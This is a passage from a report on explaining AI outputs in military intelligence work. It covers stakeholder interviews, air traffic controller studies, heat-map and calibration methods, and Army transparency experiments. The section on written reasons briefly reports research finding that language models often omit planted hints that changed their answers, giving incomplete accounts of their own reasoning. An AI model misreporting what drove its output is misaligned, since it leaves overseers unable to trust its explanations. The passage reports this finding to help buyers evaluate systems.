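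Most of the comments concerned how a system works in general, and one participant wanted only that kind of explanation. But most of the explainable AI systems the researchers knew of explained individual outputs. The two kinds of explanation overlap in practice. One developer said that enough specific examples allowed him to accept a general account. Similarly, seeing 50 earlier boxes near trees, each marked right or wrong, would teach the analyst something about how the system performs near trees.

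Many participants preferred to find things out by "poking around". One, who had used predictive models for intelligence analysis, described changing one input at a time to see how the answer changed, sometimes repeating the analysis by hand to compare the results, and dropping tools that remained baffling. The analyst using the drone tool could do the same with a practice copy by feeding it last month's footage, covering up the mud and checking whether the box disappears. She would have to do this in training or on a quiet shift, because she couldn't do it in the few seconds before the camera moves on. Another participant said that users who can't work out a system within ten minutes, without training, don't use it.

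Twelve of the 18 talked about seeking explanations from other people or outside sources, including developers, fellow users and YouTube. One found it helpful to sit next to the developers and ask "dumb questions" instead of dealing with the sales staff, but said this was often unrealistic. Another complained that companies pushing AI didn't want to discuss its limitations. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) similarly found that trust in AI often depends on how other people interact with it, including those who develop it or use its outputs.

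Hoffman's team propose that a delivered system include a way for users to send questions to its developers and get quick answers when something odd happens. This is practical and needs no advance in AI, but a unit in the field may have no connection, and the engineer who knows the answer may be off duty in a distant time zone.

### Having to explain it to a commander

The participant who had worked with predictive models also had to explain the results to commanders, and disliked having to say, "I do not really know how this answer came out". In a few cases, the participant understood a tool well enough to explain to someone else what it had done and why the answer made sense.

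The video analyst is in the same position when she writes to her commander about the barn. She can't easily put a coloured overlay into a two-line message, so she needs an explanation in words that she can repeat. A supplier who asked only whether the analyst understood the output would miss this need.

Beyond understanding individual outputs, some participants wanted to know how the AI connects with other systems and with the units that use them. The commander, for example, might simply need to know whether the analyst's message and a second report from headquarters were both based on the same AI output.

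### The Playbook

Hoffman's team turned the interviews into a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what nine groups want explained, whom or what they want access to, and what developers should watch out for. The team calls these wishes "desirements" because they are things workers believe would improve their work, not instructions an engineer could build from. The table matches six of the groups to people involved with the drone tool.

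| Person in the drone example | Playbook group | Wants to understand | Wants access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video analyst | End-user or adopter | How the system works in general and why it gave an output; the data going in and whether it might be inadequate; how to troubleshoot; costs and benefits compared with other tools | Trusted developers; a chance to explore how the system behaves |
| Instructor | Trainer | A large collection of edge cases; enough about the system to explain it to trainees and help them notice when an edge is near | Nothing listed |
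| Programme manager | Program manager or development team lead | How the system works in general; its data and assumptions; strengths, weaknesses and limits; how it will fit with other systems | Engineers, experienced practitioners and vendors who don't "dumb things down" |
| Procurement staff | Contracting and procurement | How the system works in general; the training data; data quality; biases and limits; whether the model suits operational data and the questions people will ask it | Engineers, practitioners and vendors, as above |
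| Legal adviser | Jurisprudence | Biases, assumptions and limits; the features the system relies on; what is "under the hood"; how to explain the system to clients | The development team, practitioners and a short introduction to the technology |
| Tester | System evaluator | How inputs relate to outputs; how the system handles trade-offs in operational conditions; exact definitions of the measures | Designers, experienced users, and developers when the system does something bizarre |

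The entry for end-users includes three cautions. End-users sometimes don't care how the system works, often want better explanations than they get, and need new ones when the data or conditions change. The last caution matters for a tool whose supplier may replace the model every few months.

The Playbook has no entry for a military commander. Its team leaders lead developers, not troops, and the commanders mentioned in the interviews receive explanations from someone else. The closest match may be the policy maker, who also makes decisions without operating the system. The Playbook's policy makers want a general account of the system, its limits and weaknesses, and demonstrations that include edge cases. A buyer who used that entry for a commander would be guessing, though it is close to what the commander in the drone example wanted to know.

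Some of the Playbook's entries rest on very few people. Only three of the 18 participants had legal work among their listed roles. The Playbook says that lawyers must be able to examine how a system works internally, but one participant said lawyers are content to leave part of a system as a black box. The summary of participants' roles includes no trainers, so the entry on trainers seems to come mostly from other people's ideas of what trainers need. Hoffman's team call the Playbook "a first pass", and it works best as a list of questions to put to analysts, instructors and lawyers themselves.

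One participant asked how to get AI into requirements documents, and others wanted acquisition staff trained in usability and in how to assess these systems.

### Air traffic controllers under time pressure

Civilian air traffic controllers resemble the analyst in that they have little time and their mistakes can kill people. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries in online sessions of two to three and a half hours. The controllers averaged 7.8 years of experience, and three were instructors.

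The researchers asked air traffic controllers to imagine a busy sector at peak time. An AI system detects that two aircraft are on conflicting paths and advises turning one and changing the altitude of the other. The researchers then listed 11 goals a controller might have at that point and asked, for each one, whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation. Finally, the controllers ranked the goals by importance.

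| Situation | How many of the eight wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | All eight |
| Justifying the action to a supervisor | Seven |
| Working out why the AI treated two similar conflicts differently | Six |
| Learning new solutions from the AI | Six |
| Disagreeing with the AI, adjusting its advice or balancing several objectives | About half in each case |
| Doubting whether to trust a new system | One, plus two who wanted it on demand |
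| Already agreeing with the AI | One, on demand |

The two situations at the top of this table came last when the controllers ranked the goals by importance, with median ranks of 9.25 for reports and 9.5 for talking to supervisors. Safety came first, with a median of 1.5. The differences in ranking were not statistically significant (p = 0.098), which is unsurprising with eight people. Still, the controllers agreed most about wanting explanations for tasks they considered peripheral to controlling aircraft. Two said that explanations meant for learning or comparing similar cases mattered more after live operations than during them.

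The analyst's case differs from the drone tool's on this point. A controller talks to a supervisor about his own decision, whereas the commander uses the analyst's message to make a decision. Explaining to a superior is therefore part of the analyst's live task.

During live traffic, the controllers wanted explanations in a few keywords, a display they could switch off, and perhaps a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. One preferred text or pictures to audio, which people can mishear. For reviewing events afterwards, the controllers wanted far more detail, including replays showing the surrounding traffic. Fennedy and colleagues also cite two earlier investigations in which controllers preferred the version of a tool that gave no explanation. They suggest that one problem is explanations built from features with little operational relevance.

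Five of the eight saw no point in an explanation when they doubted the system, and one argued that distrust would make any explanation suspect. Much of the case for explainable AI instead assumes that explanations win over doubtful users.

The controllers are understandably uninterested in explanations when they agree with the AI, since reading takes time, but this means they can miss errors that look right. Suppose that 13 of the 20 wrong boxes in the earlier set of 100 look right to the analyst at first glance. If she presses "Why?" only when she has doubts, she will never see an explanation for those 13. Even perfect explanations could help her with only the other seven, raising her correct decisions from 80 to 87 if she would otherwise have accepted every box. The combine harvester by the barn could easily be one of the 13. Explaining every box would cover them, but she would also spend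 time on explanations for the 80 boxes that are right. The advance warning that Hoffman's team suggest might be a better compromise, if the tool can detect when it is near its limits.

All of this came from controllers imagining how they would behave with an AI that the researchers described to them. They faced no enemy trying to fool it.

### What senior officers ask for

These studies do not include commanders, so public statements are one of the few sources on what commanders want. These statements are weaker evidence than interviews, because a general speaking at a conference is usually arguing for something and nobody asks follow-up questions.

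Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army, said in March 2026 that commanders would have to understand what data a system uses and how it turns that data into a decision. In his example, reported by The New Indian Express, a sensor detects movement in an area where only troops are supposed to be. The system classifies the movement as enemy and recommends a strike, but it has no data showing that civilians are being evacuated there. The commander pauses to ask, "What does the system not know?"

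An explanation of the model alone cannot fully answer that question. A faithful account of the output might usefully reveal the assumption that only troops were present, but not the evacuation. For that, the commander would need to know which sources feed the system and that none of them tracks civilians. Shinghal also said that a commander who ignores the AI's advice may have to answer for a lost opportunity, so even one who asks the right question may feel pressure not to wait for the answer. He wanted commanders to have enough time and the ability to override the system.

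In 2022, Thomas Kenney, then chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, said that an algorithm must show its users why it made a decision, so that they don't have to go back and ask the engineer, according to C4ISRNET. He compared this with expecting a team of Navy SEALs to explain its decisions after a deployment. That kind of debriefing suits an investigator better than an analyst who has only a few seconds. Kenney also expected AI systems to explain their decisions to one another, which is a separate engineering problem.

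In the foreword to a 2024 CETaS study, British intelligence chiefs Madeleine Alessandri (as chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee) and Anne Keast-Butler wrote that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources. An officer who knows how to question a human source would therefore have a decent starting point for assessing an AI tool.

### Does each role need its own explanation?

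Hepenstal and McNeish (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied high-risk decisions in fields such as defence and security and concluded that a "one-size-fits-all" explanation is insufficient. They recommend tailoring explanations to the person's role and to the individual components of the system. According to Hoffman's team, a focus group of 12 professionals, including developers and users, worked through scenarios with different kinds of AI and considered what they would need explained. The group raised the data, appropriate trust, the AI's limitations, how to verify and validate it, and who is responsible. Developers and users gave some of these more weight than others.

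Hoffman's team was surprised to find that people in different roles often need the same things explained in the same way. In the Playbook, six of the nine groups want access to the engineers, developers or designers. Lawyers and system integrators both want to see how the system works internally.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because roles that need different explanations can still share some content. A single page on the drone tool's training footage, typical failures and error rates near trees would be useful to the analyst, the commander, the legal adviser and the procurement officer. The analyst would need it cut to a few words beside the box, while the legal adviser would want the full version, time to read it and somebody to question. These could count as one explanation or two, depending on whether one compares the content or the display. Hoffman's team describes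 its results as consistent with those of Hepenstal and McNeish.

Tailoring explanations by component also removes some of the disagreement. If a dirty lens blurs the video, the analyst and the maintainer both need to know. If the model starts confusing harvesters with guns, the analyst needs to know when to doubt a box, and the maintainer needs to know what changed. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used interviews with criminal intelligence analysts to build a framework for explaining each component of a conversational system that retrieves information.

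The two studies still differ on what a developer should do. Hepenstal and McNeish would design explanations for the user's role. Hoffman's team doubt that a particular form or content of explanation can be matched to a particular group, since nearly all of their participants had held more than one role. They would give people more freedom to explore and ask questions. Neither study could settle the question, because both teams only asked people what they wanted. Researchers would have to give the same explanation to people in different roles and see whom it helped.

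Experience may matter as much as role. Baber and colleagues argue that agreeing on what is relevant depends on the knowledge and experience of both the explainer and the recipient. A veteran analyst may therefore have more in common with a commander who used to be an analyst than with an analyst in her first week.

A British study of intelligence analysts had similar findings. For *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), Knack, Carter and Babuta of CETaS consulted people involved in national security work about machine learning that sifts and prioritises large amounts of data. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they emphasised that much depends on the analyst's expertise. They also found that how analysts handle the output depends heavily on context, so whoever introduces such a tool needs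 to understand their real working environment. UKAuthority adds that the study criticised technical work on explainability for tending to focus on mathematics. This may help explain why so few of Hoffman's participants asked for more of what such work produces.

For the drone tool, it seems sensible to write the shared content once, then ask a few people in each job how much of it they need, in what form and when. The British ministry's duty to analyse what each group does with a system allows this. A buyer who started with separate explanations for every job title would probably pay for the same information several times.

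### When the wish and the benefit come apart

None of the three main studies measured whether explanations improved decisions. They recorded what people believed would help, and those beliefs can be wrong. The analyst might ask for details of the training footage, feel reassured by them and go on accepting the same boxes. She might also never ask for error rates by terrain, which could help her, because nobody has told her that the testers have them.

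Finding out whether an explanation helps takes a different kind of study. In a small one by Hepenstal and colleagues, ten intelligence analysts worked on a realistic investigation, five of them with a more transparent version of the system. The researchers reported that this version improved the analysts' reasoning about the data. An army could run a similar study by giving half its analysts the note about training footage and comparing how many correct decisions each group makes.

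A note that made no difference to those decisions could still be useful for other reasons. All eight air traffic controllers wanted explanations to use in the reports they would write after the aircraft had passed each other, whether safely or not. An experiment that counted only correct decisions would not measure this benefit, but the explanations would help the investigator asking about the combine harvester.

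## What explanation methods can supply

The interviewees and air traffic controllers mostly wanted to know what data went into a system and when it fails, and sometimes they wanted a brief reason. Engineers can offer them seven main kinds of explanation.

| Method | What it can answer about the box by the barn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which part of the picture raised the score? | Is that part a good reason to think there is a tank? |
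| Similar training examples | What has the tool seen before that it treats like this? | Did those examples cause the box? |
| Counterfactual | What change to the picture would make the box disappear? | How likely is it that the vehicle is real? |
| Calibrated confidence | How often are boxes with this score right? | Why did this one get this score? |
| Unfamiliar-input warning | Did the developer train the tool on scenes like this? | Is this particular box wrong? |
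| Readable model | What rule produced the box? | Is the rule any good? |
| Written reasons | What might somebody say in support of the box? | Did that reason affect the output? |

The commander mainly wants to know how likely the tool is to be wrong, and only calibrated confidence and the unfamiliar-input warning deal with that directly.

### Heat maps

The coloured overlay in the barn example is a heat map. D-RISE is a method for making heat maps for object detectors, and it needs no access to the tool's internals. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes the procedure, which for the barn would go like this:

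1. Copy the frame many times and cover a different random pattern of squares in each copy.
2. Run the tool on every copy and record how well the original box survives.
3. Give each pattern a weight, which is larger the better the box survived.
4. Add up the weighted patterns. Areas that were usually visible when the box survived come out bright.

In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) measures survival by multiplying the new box's score by its overlap with the original box. If a copy produces a box with an overlap of 0.8 and a score of 0.5, its pattern gets a weight of 0.4. If the box vanishes, the weight is zero.

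Florez-Zela used 2,000 patterns for each heat map. A tool that could process 100 copies of the image a second, one for each pattern, would need 20 seconds, and by then the analyst's camera would have moved on. The patterns also used a coarse 8 by 8 grid, which covered an area about three times as wide and high as the box. The box itself was less than three squares across, which makes it hard to tell a gun barrel from the mud below it. A quicker method in the same study needed only one pass through the network, but its maps were less faithful.

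Grad-CAM and related methods are quick because they read signals inside the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods usually take their maps from a late layer with only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image 224 pixels wide. At 7 by 7, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a single cell could contain a distant vehicle, the mud on it and part of a barn. The researchers propose a sharper version that combines several layers.

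The mud problem is plausible. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on a standard set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. It identified 99.1 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, leaving a 16-pixel frame of ground around the edge of each image, and trained and tested the network on what was left. It still identified 73.3 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

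On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicles, the background reduced accuracy once the scene changed. A network trained in two simple scenes identified 22.8 per cent of vehicles in new, cluttered scenes, but 30.8 per cent when Shaya showed it only the vehicle. This is a single-author preprint about radar, so the method applies to video but the numbers don't. Any tester who can cover up a vehicle can use the method without a heat map.

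Heat maps can reveal the same problem. An earlier study that Shaya cites used Grad-CAM on a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy and found that it relied on the surroundings for six of the ten vehicle types. But *Feature salience* (2026) argues that heat maps highlight prominent features whether or not those features help the network tell classes apart. In a well-known example, a heat map for a network that sorted cars from horses lit up a photographer's watermark, which did turn out to be specific to one of the two classes. A bright patch on a white barn door, however, may mean only that the door stands out.

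### Similar examples and altered pictures

A tool can also show the analyst which training images the network treats as similar to the current one. The network turns every picture into a long list of numbers. The tool compares the barn's list with those of the training images and displays the closest few images with their labels. If they all show tanks in churned mud and none shows a harvester, the analyst has a good reason to look again.

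Being close doesn't prove that those images caused the box. Stricter methods estimate what the model would have done if trained without certain material. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, checked such estimates by removing the highest-ranked material and retraining. It warns that a ranking can look meaningful without identifying the material that matters. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a prediction to regions of particular training images, which can expose shortcuts that ordinary heat maps miss. This method would suit the maintainer better than the analyst, who has no time to study old footage and may not have permission to see it.

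A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different output. Software searches for the smallest change to the frame that makes the tool drop its box, then shows both versions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that comparing the two reveals features the model relies on. If smoothing the mud is enough to remove the box, the tester has found that the tool wrongly relies on the mud.

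The smallest change that alters a network's classification is often speckle too faint to see, which wouldn't help the analyst understand the result. Engineers therefore limit the search to realistic changes. The limits they choose affect what it can find. If they allow changes only to the vehicle, the search can't show whether the mud around it affected the classification.

### Scores and warnings

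A network's raw score, such as the 0.87 beside the box, is not necessarily a probability, even though it looks like one. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the boxes are right, so that boxes marked 90 per cent are right nine times out of ten. Suppose testers collect 100 boxes marked 90 per cent and find that only 70 are right. If the analyst routinely skips the second sensor whenever the score reaches 90 per cent, she is accepting 30 errors in those 100 boxes when she expects 10.

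Testers can correct inaccurate confidence scores without changing the model. They run the tool on labelled footage that the developer didn't use for training, group the detection boxes by score and count how many in each group are right. The screen then shows the measured percentage instead of the original score. For example, if 70% of the boxes scored 90 are right, the screen shows 70 for those boxes.

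The corrected score can still mislead. Suppose the 100 boxes break down like this:

| Where the box was | Boxes | Right | Share right | Corrected score on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 60 | 54 | 90% | 70% |
| Near trees | 40 | 16 | 40% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

The number is now right on average but wrong both in open ground and under trees. In open ground, the original 90 was more accurate. By the barn, half under the trees, the analyst should see 40. A separate correction for each kind of terrain would solve this, provided the testers have enough labelled woodland footage and it resembles what the drone is filming today.

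A warning about unfamiliar input can help with that last condition. One method measures how far the network's internal values for a new frame are from those for the training frames, and raises a flag beyond a set distance. Another runs several separately trained models and raises a flag when they disagree. Someone has to choose the threshold. If it is too strict, the flag appears so often that the analyst ignores it, and if it is too loose, the flag doesn't appear for the barn. Unlike an explanation behind a "Why?" button, the flag appears without her asking, even when a box looks right to her.

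Simpler methods are enough for some warnings. Shaya trained networks on radar images taken from certain angles above the horizon and tested them at other angles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. An aircraft's sensor angle is generally available on board, so software could compare it with a list of the training angles and display how far it is from the nearest one.

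Shaya also found that adding training images for only some vehicle types can reduce accuracy on the rest. At a gap of 45 degrees, with no vehicle type represented at the test angle, the network got 22.4 per cent right. When most types had images from that angle but a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9 per cent, because the network assigned most of their images to the types it had seen from that angle. An army that added new footage of tanks but none of harvesters might therefore misidentify harvesters more often.

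### Reasons in words

The analyst also needs a sentence she can repeat to the commander, and a language model attached to the tool could write one. The model would receive the frame and the box and produce something like "long hull, gun barrel visible, fresh track marks". Nothing in this procedure ensures that those words reflect what the detector computed. If the detector is a separate program, the language model may have no access to its workings.

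Even when a model explains its own answer, it often omits what decided that answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a planted hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and a newer one could have a quite different rate, so a buyer would need results for the model on offer.

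Written reasons are still useful as claims to check. An analyst who reads "gun barrel visible" can look for the barrel herself. If there isn't one, she has grounds to doubt the message, but finding one doesn't show that the detector used it.

### How to test a heat map

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's internal values with random ones, layer by layer, destroying what it had learned. A map that explains the network should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as expected, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. An overlay that neatly outlines the vehicle by the barn could likewise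 impress the analyst merely because it traces edges.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that some of these results came from the choice of tasks, but researchers still use the check as a quick first filter. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from the SplitLRP method barely changed after the researchers randomised a network's last three layers, with similarity close to 1 on both measures. A method that fails this badly can't help the maintainer find out what the model has learned, though even one that passes may highlight the wrong pixels.

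In the more demanding tests, the tester hides or restores the highlighted pixels and measures how the score changes. A deletion test hides parts of the image in order of their brightness on the heat map, starting with the brightest. If the map is faithful, the score drops sharply early on and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty frame and restores the parts in the same order.

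How faithful a heat map appears in a test depends heavily on how the tester hides the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heat maps for a network that classifies breast scans. When they painted patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355, where lower is better. When they instead removed the patches from the network's calculation, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The black patches had probably distorted the network's output by themselves, because they were unlike anything in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring a faithful explanation to predict the effect of changes that were part of the model's training. The breast-scan network was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking of methods may not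 hold for more accurate networks.

Detection strength also distorts the result. Florez-Zela ran deletion tests on 600 pedestrian detections from two sets of driving footage and found that maps for weak detections seemed more faithful. The correlation between detection strength and test score was 0.70 in one set and 0.82 in the other. Much of this effect is geometric, since a curve that starts at 0.3 has less room beneath it than one that starts at 0.8. A supplier could therefore make its heat maps look more faithful by testing them on weakly detected vehicles. When Florez-Zela compared detections of similar, moderate strength from the same detector, the maps were still less faithful on one set of footage than on the other. An army would therefore need to repeat the test on footage from wherever it plans to fly.

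Two sound tests can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose one overlay highlights the barrel and another the mud, and the tool gives these scores:

| What the tool sees | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole frame | 0.87 |
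| Only the barrel | 0.50 |
| Only the mud | 0.30 |
| Everything except the barrel | 0.70 |
| Everything except the mud | 0.55 |

A sufficiency test keeps only the highlighted part of the picture and measures how far the score falls. A smaller fall is better, so the barrel (0.37) does better than the mud (0.57). A comprehensiveness test removes the highlighted part, so a larger fall is better, and the mud (0.32) does better than the barrel (0.17). A third test, infidelity, checks whether the numbers in the map predict how far the score moves when the picture changes.

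Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use has to justify the choice of test. For a buyer who worries that the tool will fail in a dry summer, comprehensiveness is the better test because it measures what happens without the mud. The supplier might well report the result of the other test in its brochure.

Testers can judge a heat map more reliably when they already know which part of the image matters. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles onto busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every shape. Their networks identified about 99 per cent of the shapes, and the background couldn't have helped, so any background a heat map highlighted was an error. They also checked, using ordinary photographs, whether a meaningless map could score well. The map, which had the same middling value at nearly every pixel, did about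 as well as real heat maps on Average Drop, a widely used measure, but badly on ROAD, which compares the effect of removing the most and least important pixels.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a false clue in a growing share of the images and checks whether an explanation assigns less importance to genuine features as the network comes to depend on the clue. The drone tool's developer could train several copies of the model, adding a small mark to the corner of more tank pictures for each copy. This would test the failure the army fears most, but it requires the training footage and the right to retrain the model.

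An explanation method can pass every test and still be wrong about a particular detection. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, research with US Army Research Laboratory involvement, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that common faithfulness scores can be unreliable for individual heat maps. A tester can tell an analyst that the heat maps are usually sound on footage like hers, but can't guarantee that the one on her screen is.

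### One package for several people

The analyst's caption, the commander's summary and the investigator's records may contradict one another if they come from different sources. Preece and Cerutti propose a single "explanation object" with three layers that software can unpack to suit each recipient.

The first layer, traceability, is used here in a narrower sense than usual. It links the explanation to the model's internal state, so that the explanation isn't entirely made up afterwards. The second layer, justification, puts the result into terms a person can use, such as "tracked vehicle, because of the hull and track marks". The third, assurance, refers to the relevant policies and gives the recipient grounds for confidence, for example by showing that the system considered whether the object was farm machinery.

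In their example, software watching a marketplace through security cameras detects what looks like violence. The system retrieves recent sound recordings and finds rhythmic chanting, which suggests a harmless local dance. The first layer of the explanation would show the movements that set off the alarm, the second would show what they mean, and the third would show evidence that the system had compared harmless possibilities with aggressive ones. A person with local knowledge might have to recognise the dance.

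In the barn case, the analyst could read one line from the second layer, the commander could look at the third, and the investigator could open the first layer weeks later. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that traceability generally requires logs, and that the cost of creating and storing them counts against the benefit.

The best part of the proposal is the link between layers, which lets somebody notice when the caption mentions a gun barrel but the record underneath points to mud. In the marketplace example, however, the first layer is itself a kind of heat map, so all the doubts about heat maps apply to it. Preece and Cerutti present a concept and do not report a trial with operators. The supplier would also have to decide early to record the internal state, since nobody can recover it later from a screenshot.

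### Explain the opaque model, or build a readable one?

Some researchers would avoid most of these tests by using a model that people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points table. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from how the model works.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time, because if it matched the model on every input, nobody would need the model. She also disputed that interpretable models are less accurate, at least where the data comes in meaningful columns. One of her examples, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

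The opposing argument is that results matter more than reasons. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understood, and gives priority to proven accuracy. The British ministry takes much the same position in paragraph 60. London's comparison is weaker in war. A drug works on much the same bodies next year, but an enemy will deliberately change what the system has to recognise, for example by repainting tanks, so test results go out of date faster.

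In *Managing Expectations*, a brief on military uses of explainable AI, Mohan (2022) presents it as fact that high-performing systems are harder to explain and that explainable ones perform poorly because they are simple, but she gives no measurements. The limited evidence available varies greatly with the kind of data.

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to video than to arrest records, because no short rule about individual pixels will find a tank. Readable vision models instead compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as an image of a turret. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, tested this method on bird photographs in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Their networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the standard versions.

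If the drone tool lost the full 3.5 points of accuracy, it would make 35 more mistakes in every 1,000 decisions. The readable version would be worth having only if its explanations helped people catch at least 35 more mistakes in those 1,000 decisions than they otherwise would, and experiments with operators would have to show whether they do. The 3.5-point figure also comes from bird pictures, which are very different from grainy footage of farmland, and from networks that are several generations old. A buyer could get a better figure by running both kinds of model on the army's own footage.

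Vision models designed to be readable may also be harder to interpret than they look. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) showed that faint noise or ordinary image compression could change which parts such a network rated as similar. An analyst would see a sensible-looking match between two turrets and still not know which shared features the network based the match on.

A hybrid tool could use opaque models to detect a barrel, tracks and a hull, and a readable rule to combine their outputs. The analyst could then see that the tool had counted a barrel, check the picture and overrule it. The barrel detector might still be responding to mud, though, so the tests would still be necessary for each detector.

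Rudin's case is much stronger for software that ranks threats by speed, altitude, heading and distance. These inputs are meaningful, so an army buying such a tool has good reason to ask for a readable model first and accept an opaque one only if the supplier shows that it performs better.

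## What experiments with operators found

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers typically have software give participants advice that is sometimes wrong. Some participants see reasons with the advice and others don't, and the researchers count how often each group correctly accepts or rejects it. Much of the military research of this kind comes from the US Army and involves people who supervise uncrewed vehicles.

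### What, why and what next

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of what software should show the person supervising it. They called it the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, and in these studies it is usually a program that plans routes or assigns vehicles. As Wright, Chen and colleagues explain in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, the model has three levels:

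1. *What* the agent is trying to do, and what is happening around it.
2. *Why* it is doing that.
3. *What should happen next*, including how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the agent is.

The levels follow an older account of situation awareness, in which people first perceive their surroundings, then understand what they mean, then predict what will happen. For the drone tool, level one might be the box and a note that the tool is searching for armoured vehicles. Level two might be "long hull, track marks". Level three might be "40 per cent likely to be right; will lose sight of it under the trees in 20 seconds".

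Chen's team uses "transparency" for how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Tomsett and colleagues use it for information about a system's internals and training data. An Army display could therefore be highly transparent in Chen's sense and show nothing about the summer footage that the developer used to train the model. Chen's three levels mostly concern the plan or output in front of the operator, so an army would still have to teach operators about the system's general weaknesses some other way.

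The model addresses a known problem with automation. As software takes over more of a job, the person moves from doing it to supervising it, loses track of the situation and starts to accept whatever the software recommends. Wright and colleagues point out that the reason was not fully understood. Operators might be complacent, or they might realise that they don't know enough to overrule the machine. Showing the software's reasons would help operators who lack information, but might not help those who have stopped checking.

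### Choosing between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, an intelligent agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because it lacked information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

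As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase. The researchers contrasted this with earlier work, in which better performance had come with more effort and slower responses.

These results are encouraging, but they partly depend on how the agent failed. Its reasoning may have been sound given the information it had. The participant had other information and could see from the agent's reasons that it had left this out. If the agent picked the fastest boat because it prioritized speed, and the commander had asked for a quiet approach, the mistake is easy to spot. This is close to the Indian general's question about what information the system lacks. But when a detector mistakes mud for a tank, the video analyst usually has no message from headquarters that contradicts the box, so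 she has less to check the detector's reason against.

Two related studies, reported in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), also found that displays based on the Army's model could improve performance without necessarily adding to workload. Trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and did not rise further when designers added information about uncertainty. That seems healthy, since operators who learn that software is uncertain have no particular reason to trust it more, and should sometimes trust it less.

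The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes similar Australian research on plans for commanders, led by Tim Miller and funded by the country's Defence Science and Technology Group. The team used theories of how people understand complex situations to draw explanations from an AI planner's decision-making. In a series of experiments, people who received these explanations allocated resources better and trusted the planner more than people who received none. The university gives no figures and refers to the participants only as "people", so they may not have been commanders. The work led to a three-year project on complex maritime scenarios, where intelligence analysts have to judge both a decision and the information behind it.

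The explanations could have increased both performance and trust in two ways. They may have helped people separate good advice from bad, or they may only have made people follow the planner more often, which improves the score whenever the planner is mostly right. To distinguish these from each other, the researchers would need to count how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, rather than rely on a single performance figure.

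### Sixty people and a convoy

Wright and colleagues kept those counts separate, which makes theirs the most informative of the Army experiments. Participants supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. When the map showed a possible threat, fog or heavy traffic ahead, a program called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant had to accept it or keep to the original route.

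Command sent messages reporting whether each hazard was real or had cleared. If the fog on the map had already lifted, the participant should have rejected the detour. These updates were easy to miss because messages arrived about every 30 seconds and some were for other units. Participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer questions about the situation.

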